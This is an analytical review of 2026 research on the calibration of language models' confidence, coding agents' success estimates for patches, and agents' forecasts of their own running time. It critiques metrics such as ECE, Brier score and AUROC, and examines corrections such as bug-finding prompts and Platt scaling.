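In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that produce high confidence ratings. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For questions a model got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one and left everything else the same. They then traced which components accounted for the change in the confidence rating.

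To test whether these components react to the truth of the answer, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen with other substitutes. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows how much each substitution reduced the model's internal preference for high confidence figures over low ones, and how many of the ten most important components were the same as in the original test.

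| Substitute | Example | Reduction | Components shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | 8.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | 8.24 | 9 of 10 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | 7.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | Board game | 8.68 | 7 of 10 |

Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. The components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model originally gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. A prompt that acts mainly on components like these can lower the confidence figure without the model reassessing the answer.

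This finding covers only particular components of the model. Zhao and colleagues searched for them only in cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised it, the ten most important components were entirely different, and those may well be sensitive to the truth. The substitution test used a single 3-billion-parameter model and one set of questions, so it is weak evidence about much larger systems.

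The researchers then weakened the overconfidence signal in the ten components while the model stated its confidence. The answers were already fixed, so only the confidence could change. Llama's results on 14,267 factual questions were as follows.

| Strength of the intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
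| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Both scores improved greatly, so lowering confidence did make these estimates more accurate. The model had been so overconfident that almost any reduction would have helped. Choosing between strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 is harder, because ECE is better at 0.6 and the Brier score is better at 0.5. Since the answers are the same at both strengths, the better Brier score at 0.5 despite worse calibration suggests that the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better at that strength.

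At 0.6, the model may have lost most of that ability. A model that gets a fifth of its answers right and states 20% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, close to Llama's result. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the ability was lost.

The researchers also compared their intervention inside the model with standard statistical recalibration, fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half. Platt scaling, a common recalibration technique, reached a lower ECE than the intervention in all four comparisons. The researchers say they aimed to explain overconfidence, and they do not claim to have the best correction.

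### Good scores without judging the answer

Confidence estimates can also be insensitive to the answer itself in larger models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including some with over 100 billion parameters. Most methods barely distinguished between answers that meant the same thing and answers that meant different things.

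Ordinary scores can miss this problem. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a difficulty between 0 and 1 and generated ten answers to it, which were less likely to be right for harder questions. One estimator used only the difficulty, so it gave the same confidence to all ten answers to a question, right or wrong. It still achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

The same could happen with estimates for plans. Suppose software migrations usually run late and office moves usually don't, and a model bases its estimates only on these rates, not on the details of each plan. On a mixed set of projects, its estimates would be well calibrated and discriminate well, but they wouldn't help a company choose between two plans for the same migration. To detect this, an evaluator would need to compare the estimates for successful and failed plans of the same kind.

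### Suppressing the phrases that go with high confidence

Some wording changes seem to improve more than the average. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) collected nine models' written reasoning on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and used regression to find which short phrases went with high confidence in the final answer. For DeepSeek's R1 Qwen, these included variants of "looking at the options" and "answer, wait, let". They then told each model to avoid its five most influential phrases and reran the questions.

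Confidence is the probability the model assigned internally to its chosen option. The Brier scores seem to be summed over all the options, so they are higher than scores for a single yes-or-no forecast. Each cell shows the result before and after the instruction.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 62.7% → 63.0% | 0.334 → 0.318 | 0.713 → 0.700 | 0.502 → 0.510 |
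| R1 Llama | 62.0% → 25.1% | 0.245 → 0.079 | 0.615 → 0.769 | 0.691 → 0.528 |
| Qwen3 | 75.9% → 82.6% | 0.198 → 0.166 | 0.450 → 0.344 | 0.604 → 0.566 |
| Nemotron | 51.0% → 55.3% | 0.415 → 0.334 | 0.896 → 0.859 | 0.517 → 0.637 |
| Phi-4 | 79.5% → 73.4% | 0.199 → 0.194 | 0.405 → 0.448 | 0.562 → 0.689 |
| GPT-oss | 78.3% → 79.5% | 0.191 → 0.191 | 0.412 → 0.401 | 0.532 → 0.546 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2% → 28.2% | 0.121 → 0.146 | 0.685 → 0.774 | 0.733 → 0.599 |
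| Qwen 2.5 | 27.4% → 50.1% | 0.329 → 0.205 | 0.944 → 0.657 | 0.587 → 0.777 |
| Phi-4 mini | 66.0% → 65.4% | 0.285 → 0.128 | 0.640 → 0.720 | 0.509 → 0.711 |

ECE improved for seven of the nine models, AUROC for six and the Brier score for five. Only R1 Qwen, Nemotron and Qwen 2.5 improved on all three, and R1 Qwen's gains were slight. GPT-oss improved a little on AUROC and the Brier score, and its ECE stayed level.

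The instruction made Llama 3.3 worse on every measure. R1 Llama had the lowest ECE in the table after suppression, but its accuracy had dropped to 25%, about what random guessing would achieve with four options, and its confidence had fallen to match. A developer who looked only at calibration would have picked the model that the instruction damaged most. Ozaki and colleagues state in their abstract that suppression works without a drop in performance, but performance dropped for both Llama models and Phi-4.

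The remaining models had mixed results. Qwen3 answered more questions correctly and had a better Brier score, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both Phi models' confidence got better at separating them, but their Brier scores got worse. Phi-4's drop in accuracy may explain this. Phi-4 mini's accuracy hardly changed, so the more likely reason is that ECE and AUROC consider only the chosen option, while the Brier score also counts errors on the others.

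In a second experiment, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to use the phrases, expecting this to make overconfidence worse, but ECE improved in five of the nine models. For R1 Qwen, it improved slightly more than under suppression. Some of the benefit of suppression may therefore come from adding any instruction about wording, whichever phrases it encourages or forbids.

The results for Nemotron are the best evidence that the phrases themselves have an effect. Suppressing them raised its AUROC from 0.517 to 0.637 and lowered its ECE to 0.334, while using them raised its AUROC only to 0.544 and lowered its ECE to 0.409. Qwen 2.5 shows a similar difference, but its accuracy nearly doubled from near chance when the phrases were suppressed, so the change in its answers probably explains much of its improvement.

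Even where suppression works in one model, a developer can't assume the same prompt will work in another. The same phrase often went with high confidence in one model and had no effect, or the opposite effect, in another, so each model needs its own list of phrases and test against known answers.

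## Coding agents asked to look for bugs in a patch

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task by itself, reading and editing files and running commands. Estimating whether it will succeed is much like estimating whether a plan will, except that hidden tests soon show the outcome. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues used such tasks to study a popular correction for optimism, which is to tell a reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work is right.

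The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, each wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) for every task. Another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, so a stronger reviewer could not explain any difference between estimates. It gave one estimate before the work began, based on the task description and existing code, three more after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and another after reading the finished patch. It could read files but could not see test results.

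The bug-finding reviewer received the same finished patch as the ordinary reviewer. Its prompt was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability.

35% of GPT's patches, 22% of Gemini's and 27% of Claude's passed the tests. The ordinary reviewers' estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, which was too high by 34 to 55 percentage points. Each arrow in the table runs from the ordinary reviewer to the bug-finding one.

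| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.77 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Average fall, patches that passed | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Average fall, patches that failed | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

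### Where the estimates fell

For the last two rows, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the bug-finding reviewer's estimate from the ordinary reviewer's for each patch, then averaged the differences separately for patches that passed and patches that failed. A larger average drop in the estimate for failed patches indicates a selective shift, while an equal drop for both groups indicates a uniform one.

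GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on average in the two groups (p = 0.70), and its AUROC did not improve. The paper calls this a pure uniform shift, but that describes only the averages. If every estimate had fallen by the same amount, AUROC would have stayed at exactly 0.58, so some patches must have changed places in the ranking.

Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, and both models' AUROC rose. This pattern is consistent with a selective shift, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

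One patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, shows how the prompt can help. It was a one-line fix for a missing search identifier, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of passing. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. But a reviewer told to find problems will also find some in patches that pass, so examples like this can't show whether the prompt helps overall.

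The test can mislead if nobody also checks AUROC. Suppose a prompt made a model halve every estimate below 0.8 and leave the rest unchanged. If failed patches were slightly more common below 0.8, the average estimate for failed patches would fall further than the average for successful ones. But the patches would stay in the same order, so AUROC would not change, and the reviewer would have learned nothing about any of them.

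Most of the improvement in accuracy came from lower average estimates, even in the two models with a selective shift. The formula for a uniform shift predicts that lowering the averages this much would improve the Brier score by about 0.08 for GPT, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. The actual improvements were 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10. Gemini's larger fall on failed patches should have improved its score further, but its estimates also seem to have become more spread out, which cancelled that gain.

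The bug-finding reviewers were still poor forecasters. Answering 50% for every patch would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of theirs.

The paper also reports that ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, while bug-finding reviewers did so for only 45%. Any reduction in estimates would lower that share. For the opposite error, rating a successful patch below 30%, the paper gives only an average of 11% across all methods, so we can't tell how often the bug-finding prompt led reviewers to make it.

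### What a fitted correction could do instead

Platt scaling corrects probabilities with a curve fitted to past outcomes. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + c)),

where s is the original estimate. The numbers a and c are chosen to give the best log score on cases with known outcomes. Changing c moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. With a = 1 and c = −1.35, for example, an estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.39, 0.73 becomes 0.35 and 0.50 becomes 0.30. As long as a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order and AUROC does not change.

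Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a correction with only two fitted numbers, to the ordinary GPT reviewer's estimates. The corrected estimates were far better calibrated than those from the bug-finding prompt, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30, and they kept the ordinary reviewer's AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling also didn't require longer reviews. Bug-finding reviews averaged 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary ones.

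The paper doesn't specify whether the curve was fitted and tested on the same tasks, but an ECE of 0.01 suggests some reuse. Even if a forecaster knew that the true success rate was 35%, the observed rate in a fresh set of 100 tasks would typically differ from it by about 4 points by chance. On new tasks, the corrected estimates would probably have an ECE above 0.01, though they would have to do very badly to reach 0.30.

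The evidence that the prompt added no information is the AUROC and the equal falls in the estimates for good and bad patches. The low ECE is not enough to show this, since answering 35% for every patch would also have had an ECE of zero. Recalibrating both reviewers' estimates and comparing their Brier or log scores on new tasks would be a more direct check. Any advantage the bug-finding reviewer still had would then come from having more information about the patches. Claude's bug-finding reviewer might well keep an advantage, but the paper gives a recalibrated result only for GPT.

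AUROC, by contrast, can miss changes in calibration. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that applying Platt scaling to agents' stated confidence on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, changed AUROC by only 0.3 standard errors but changed a strictly proper score by about 43 standard errors. Training on outcomes can also improve calibration without teaching agents much about individual cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) attributes much of its agents' gain in ECE and Brier score to learning the base rate.

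Recalibration needs a record of outcomes. A team can use the bug-finding prompt without one, but then it can't know whether the prompt is helping. The record also has to come from similar tasks. If GPT gave the same estimates on an easier set where 80% of patches passed, a curve fitted on SWE-bench Pro would lower their average to about 0.35, much further from 0.80 than the bug-finding reviewer's 0.61.

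### Doubt that grows during the work

The estimates given partway through each task fell without any instruction to be critical.

| | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.67, 0.63, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 | 27% |

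Claude's estimate fell on 97% of tasks, and its average estimate ended 10 points below the base rate. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, so someone checking only the direction of the change or the calibration would prefer the final estimates. But AUROC dropped almost to chance. An agent that stopped whenever its estimate fell below some threshold would have been about as likely to abandon a good attempt as a bad one.

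Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (0.46) than on tasks that failed (0.38), a selective shift in the wrong direction. The p-value is 0.04, which is weak evidence because the researchers ran the same test on three models. Gemini's estimates also fell, by 20 points, but its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

More optimistic estimates sometimes ranked the patches better. Kaddour and colleagues took either the lower or the higher of two estimates, one made before the work and one made afterwards by the ordinary reviewer. Taking the lower estimate improved GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher estimate was the most overconfident method tested on GPT and Claude, but it also had the best AUROC for both, at 0.68 and 0.65 respectively. This method would be rejected if the only test were whether it lowered estimates, although a fitted correction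 could remove the optimism and keep the ranking.

According to the paper, when the two estimates disagree, "the more cautious one is usually correct". In a set where at least 65% of patches fail, the lower of two estimates is closer to the outcome most of the time, whatever the reasons for that estimate.

Having another model review the work can lower estimates too. In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 51% for Gemini's patches and 74% for its own. On Gemini's patches, GPT's AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than chance, and its ECE was 0.44, compared with 0.38 on its own patches. The two sets of patches were different and small, so the result shows only that a reviewer's lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

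### What 100 tasks can settle

A sample of 100 tasks is enough to show that these agents were overconfident. With 35 successes, the margin of error on the base rate is about 9 points, and GPT's ordinary reviewer overestimated it by 38 points. Repeating the work would also give somewhat different success rates. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, and found that a model's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. This variation is small compared with the agents' overestimates of 34 to 55 points.

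AUROC is much less certain because its precision depends on the number of successes as well as the number of tasks, and Claude had only 27 successes. Moving one successful patch from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise AUROC by almost 0.04, so two or three such moves would account for Claude's whole improvement.

The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.42 to 0.67 with ordinary review and 0.51 to 0.76 with bug-finding. The latter is the only one of the paper's seven intervals entirely above 0.5. The data can't prove that the bug-finding prompt didn't help GPT, because its interval of 0.42 to 0.68 is consistent with a modest improvement or a modest loss.

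The published p-values and intervals allow a rough estimate of how many tasks would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which is the usual aim. The figures below assume that the true effects are as large as those observed and that success rates stay the same.

| Claim to be tested | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The prompt lowers Claude's estimates | 20 |
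| The prompt lowers Gemini's estimates | 60 |
| Claude's estimates fall more for failed patches | 270 |
| Gemini's estimates fall more for failed patches | 440 |
| Claude's AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.64 | 400 to 800 |

The range in the last row depends on how closely the two reviewers' estimates agree, since errors they share cancel in the comparison. If the true effects are half as large as those observed, each figure must be four times as large. A direction-only test therefore needs far fewer patches and is also easier to pass. Twenty patches could show convincingly that Claude had become less optimistic, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether it could tell good patches from bad ones.

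*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* also reports that estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary reviewer's for all three models, at 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is significant on its own. The paper suggests that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the exact setting needed without outside documentation. The reviewer who saw the patch gave 82%, and the patch failed. The preprint says only that earlier estimates tend to do better, a qualification that the conference abstract leaves out.

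### Lower estimates on harder tasks

Models also lower their estimates when a task looks harder, but not always by enough. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing software. GLM-5.2 is large, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times. Each arrow in the table goes from the result on an easier benchmark of 100 tasks to the result on a harder one of 89. The average estimate is the sum of the other two columns.

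| | Success rate | Overconfidence gap (points) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% → 62.3% | 13 → 15 | 86% → 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% → 31.5% | 22 → 24 | 77% → 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% → 21.6% | 38 → 41 | 80% → 63% |

All three models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew. It grew by only two or three points, which could be chance with so few tasks. The estimates reflected most of the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. Nobody had told the models to be less optimistic, but the result shows why a developer can't infer from lower estimates that overconfidence has shrunk.

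Repeated attempts at a task show how accurate an estimate for it was. On a task that involved authenticating a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, or 81%, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time. An instruction that lowered both estimates by 20 points would have made Qwen3.5-9B's estimate more accurate and GLM-5.2's less accurate.

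On the easier benchmark, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had given its own overall success rate as its estimate for every task, the scores would have been lower (better), at about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Even GLM-5.2, the least overconfident of the three, did not improve its Brier score by estimating each task separately.

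Suvarna and colleagues also ran a test whose result would not change if a model lowered all its scores by the same amount. They gave each model 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at each task, had the model score them one by one, and kept the attempt with the highest score. On the easier benchmark, choosing at random would have succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have succeeded 85.0% of the time. Qwen's choices succeeded 54.2% of the time, Tmax's 55.4% and GLM's 64.6%. A team could test a bug-finding prompt the same way, by checking whether the patches rated highest under that prompt pass more often.

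### Newer models

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Anthropic's later Claude 5.5 models as reviewers. They kept the reviewer's instructions the same and changed the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. Each model accepted or rejected the same 90 patches to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards and 35 were correct. Balanced agreement is the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, so random guessing would average 0.5.

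| Low → medium → high effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches accepted | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 → 26 → 25 | 33 → 33 → 33 | 0.635 → 0.735 → 0.744 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 → 33 → 27 | 33 → 32 → 32 | 0.644 → 0.657 → 0.712 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 → 35 → 28 | 33 → 28 → 31 | 0.581 → 0.582 → 0.688 |

At high effort, Opus accepted 12 fewer wrong patches than at low effort and just as many correct ones. Going from low to medium effort made Haiku stricter almost uniformly, with acceptance falling by 15 percentage points for wrong patches and 14 for correct ones. A team that counted only the wrong patches caught would have seen this as an improvement. At high effort, Haiku became stricter with wrong patches and more lenient with correct ones.

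The reasons given for the rejections are consistent with this. Language models classified whether each rejection of a wrong patch named the defect that made the patch wrong. When Haiku went from low to medium effort, rejections that named the right defect rose from 9 to 12, and those that named something else rose from 2 to 7. Across all three models, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch did so even though their comments described the defect.

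These results depend on labels that can be disputed. The stricter tests derive from the official fixes, and for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, a language model judged that the original request did not require what the test checked. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically clear for any of the three models. The study was preregistered only for Opus. Its separate counts of correct patches rejected and wrong patches accepted are still the right way to evaluate a stricter reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also measures both errors.

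The bias may change direction between generations of a model. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict the percentage score their programs would get on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average and predicted high scores even for programs that failed. In a slightly different version of the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its score, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A bug-finding prompt that suited Opus 4.8 might therefore make Opus 5's predictions even less accurate.

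In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison as the shift test on thousands of questions, but with a different correction. They showed each of four models how similar past tasks had turned out and how confident it had been at the time, then asked for a revised estimate. Across 24 combinations of model and question set, confidence fell by an average of 0.18 on wrong answers and 0.06 on right ones, and it fell more on wrong answers in every combination. Asking for a second estimate without showing the record did not help, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it lowered AUROC from 0.744 to 0.663.

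The record was less useful for judging patches. On about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the revised estimates ranked the patches less accurately than the original estimates did for three of the four models. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the revised estimate with the success rate on similar past tasks, the AUROC was at least as high as that of the original estimate for every model.

Rewarding only doubt can also make agents worse at their work. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 agents a mix of possible and impossible customer-service tasks. They searched for prompts and control software that made the agents better at giving up on the impossible ones. The version that did best on the tasks used in the search did no better than the starting version on new impossible tasks; both handled 8 of 32 correctly. On 32 new tasks that could be completed,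 its successes fell from 19 to 9. A separate search that also rewarded finishing the possible tasks produced a version that completed 19 and never gave up on one by mistake. The researchers ran each new task only once, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 19 successes to 9 is hard to attribute to chance.

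## Agents' estimates of their own running time

People usually underestimate how long their work will take, so the standard advice is to allow more time. Several language models overestimate how long their own work will take, so following that advice would make their estimates worse.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 short tasks, such as summarising a document, finding a bug or solving a logic puzzle. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need for a task, then did the task while a timer ran. The table gives the median ratio of estimated to actual time and the correlation between the two. A median ratio above 1 means the typical estimate was too long.

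| | Median ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Suppose a prompt raised every model's time estimates by 20%. GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual time would rise from 6.11 to 7.33, further from the accurate value of 1, while OLMo's would rise from 0.55 to 0.66, closer to it. Both changes would count as improvements in a test that checks only whether estimates went up. The four- to sevenfold overestimate reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the two GPT models.

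Even the direction of a model's error can depend on whether the evaluator uses the median or the mean. OLMo's median ratio of estimated to actual time is 0.55, so most of its estimates were too short, but its mean ratio is 1.48. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so a few very long estimates can outweigh many short ones in the mean. If one estimate is double the actual time and another is half of it, the mean ratio is 1.25, although both are off by a factor of two. A developer who saw only OLMo's mean would shorten its estimates and make more than half of them worse.

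### What rescaling can fix

Dividing all GPT-5's estimates by 6.11 brings the median ratio to 1, but the correlation stays at 0.55 because scaling every estimate by the same number doesn't affect it. Doubling OLMo's estimates brings its median ratio to 1.10, so they are about right on average. Its correlation stays at −0.06, so the doubled estimates still give no idea which tasks take longer.

A single correction factor may not suit all tasks either. OLMo's estimates were 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks but only 0.39 times the actual time for very hard ones. Doubling them would bring the estimates for very hard tasks to 0.78 times the actual time but raise those for easy tasks to 3.58 times.

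Bias can also get worse while correlation improves. When Qwen3-8B used its optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, its median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59, because the estimates didn't allow for the time spent on extra reasoning. But the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.44. (The main table gives the correlation without thinking mode as 0.18 and the appendix gives it as 0.03; with 68 tasks, neither is distinguishable from zero.) Someone checking only the bias would turn thinking mode off. Multiplying the new estimates by 1.7 would remove most of the bias and keep the better correlation.

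GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual running time fell from 7.78 at its lowest effort setting to 3.78 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes this gain in accuracy to the work taking longer, not to better estimating. Similarly, people's padded estimates become more accurate when they work slowly.

Feedback seemed to improve GPT-5's estimates, but the test was too small to show how. GPT-5 estimated how long five tasks would take, did them, learned how far off it had been on one of them, then estimated five new ones. Its average ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 13.2 to 2.3. In the paper's example of the feedback, GPT-5 learns that it overestimated by a factor of 4.2. Dividing the first five estimates by 4.2 would have lowered their average ratio to 3.1, so the model may have done little more than rescale. The new tasks also differed from the old ones, and five are too few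 to tell whether GPT-5 got better at judging which would take longest.

### Which of two tasks takes longer

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, because one task typically took two to four times as long as the other. He then picked 26 harder pairs, and the four models got between 46% and 58% of these right, about the same as guessing.

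In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, writing a small caching program, labelled hard, took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11 pairs, while the other three models got five or six right. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, so if all four models were guessing, the chance that at least one would do that badly is roughly 12%.

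A low score on these pairs is also weaker evidence of poor estimates than it seems. The pairs were chosen because the task that looks harder takes less time, so any model that judges by difficulty will do badly on them, even if difficulty is a good guide to most tasks. GPT-5's score suggests that it does judge by difficulty. Some of the pairs were close to ties, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4, a difference too small to matter for scheduling work. The random pairs are a better test of whether the estimates are useful, though the hard pairs show more about how the model makes them.

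### Newer agents and longer tasks

*AgentTime* tested more recent agents on work that takes minutes or hours. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and include exam questions, software engineering, office work on a computer and research projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 forecast how many minutes each task would take. Each agent then did the task with no time limit, in a separate session so that it couldn't work towards its forecast.

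The typical miss in the table is the factor by which a forecast was wrong in either direction, so forecasts of half and double the actual time both count as 2. The typical miss and the average ratio are both geometric means, so that a few very long forecasts don't dominate them.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
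| Median actual time (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

All three agents overestimated their running time on average, but about a third of Astra's and Fable's forecasts were not overestimates. Dividing each forecast by the agent's average ratio of forecast to actual time would make Sol's forecasts much more accurate but barely improve the others'. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Sol's typical miss would fall from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, Astra's from 2.9 to 2.8 and Fable's from 2.6 to 2.5. Most of the remaining error varies from task to task, so no single correction factor can remove it.

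Some of the error is also luck, because the same agent takes different amounts of time on different attempts at the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. If running times vary by a similar amount, even a perfect forecaster would miss by a factor of about 1.3, well short of 2.6.

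The forecasts rose with the length of the tasks. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's and Fable's forecasts were about eight times as long on average, and Astra's about 13 times. *AgentTime* doesn't report how strongly forecasts and times correlate, but the margins of error on these trends imply a correlation of around 0.7 on a logarithmic scale. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-5's correlation on the same scale was 0.65. The newer agents may be no better at telling short tasks from long ones, because a high correlation is easier to get when tasks range from seconds to hours.

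The two papers therefore agree on the direction of the error for OpenAI's models but not on its size. The difference could come from the newer models, the longer tasks or the software through which the agents worked. Task length probably explains some of it. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 forum post on an earlier stage of the AgentTime project, reports that forecasts were worst on short tasks and were close to the actual times only on tasks that took several hours.

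The post also shows how badly a correction can transfer, even for the same model. It reports that Sol's forecasts were about seven times too long on a mix of tasks with many more short exam questions than the final set. On the final set, the ratio of forecast to actual time averaged about 3. If a developer had divided those forecasts by seven, the average ratio would have fallen to 0.43. The corrected forecasts would have averaged less than half the actual times, introducing the planning fallacy in an agent that didn't have it. The post doesn't explain how the ratios were averaged, so the averaging method may account for some of the gap between seven and three.

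In one of Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-4o used tools on six longer jobs and overestimated its running time on some but underestimated it on others. For two jobs that took about ten seconds, its estimates were 11 and 15 times the actual time. The other four jobs each ran for between 609 and 616 seconds, and for three of them its estimates were only 0.4 to 0.8 of the actual time. The similar durations suggest that a time limit stopped all four runs. If so, the three low estimates were even further below the time GPT-4o would have needed.

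### A good average from a flat guess

Before the main experiment, the AgentTime project asked two older agents to forecast how long they would need to rebuild a program from scratch. Both gave roughly an hour and a half for most programs.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (minutes) | 99 | 72 |
| Average actual time (minutes) | 85 | 17.5 |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
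| Forecast for a job that takes ten times as long | 1.7 times as long | 1.5 times as long |

Opus looks far better calibrated than GPT-5.5, but only because its work happened to take about as long as its usual guess. On the programs it finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as inflated as GPT-5.5's. Dividing GPT-5.5's forecasts by four would make it look as good as Opus on average, but neither agent's forecasts would help much in telling short programs from long ones. The agents gave each forecast at the start of the session in which they did the work, so the forecast may also have influenced how long they worked.

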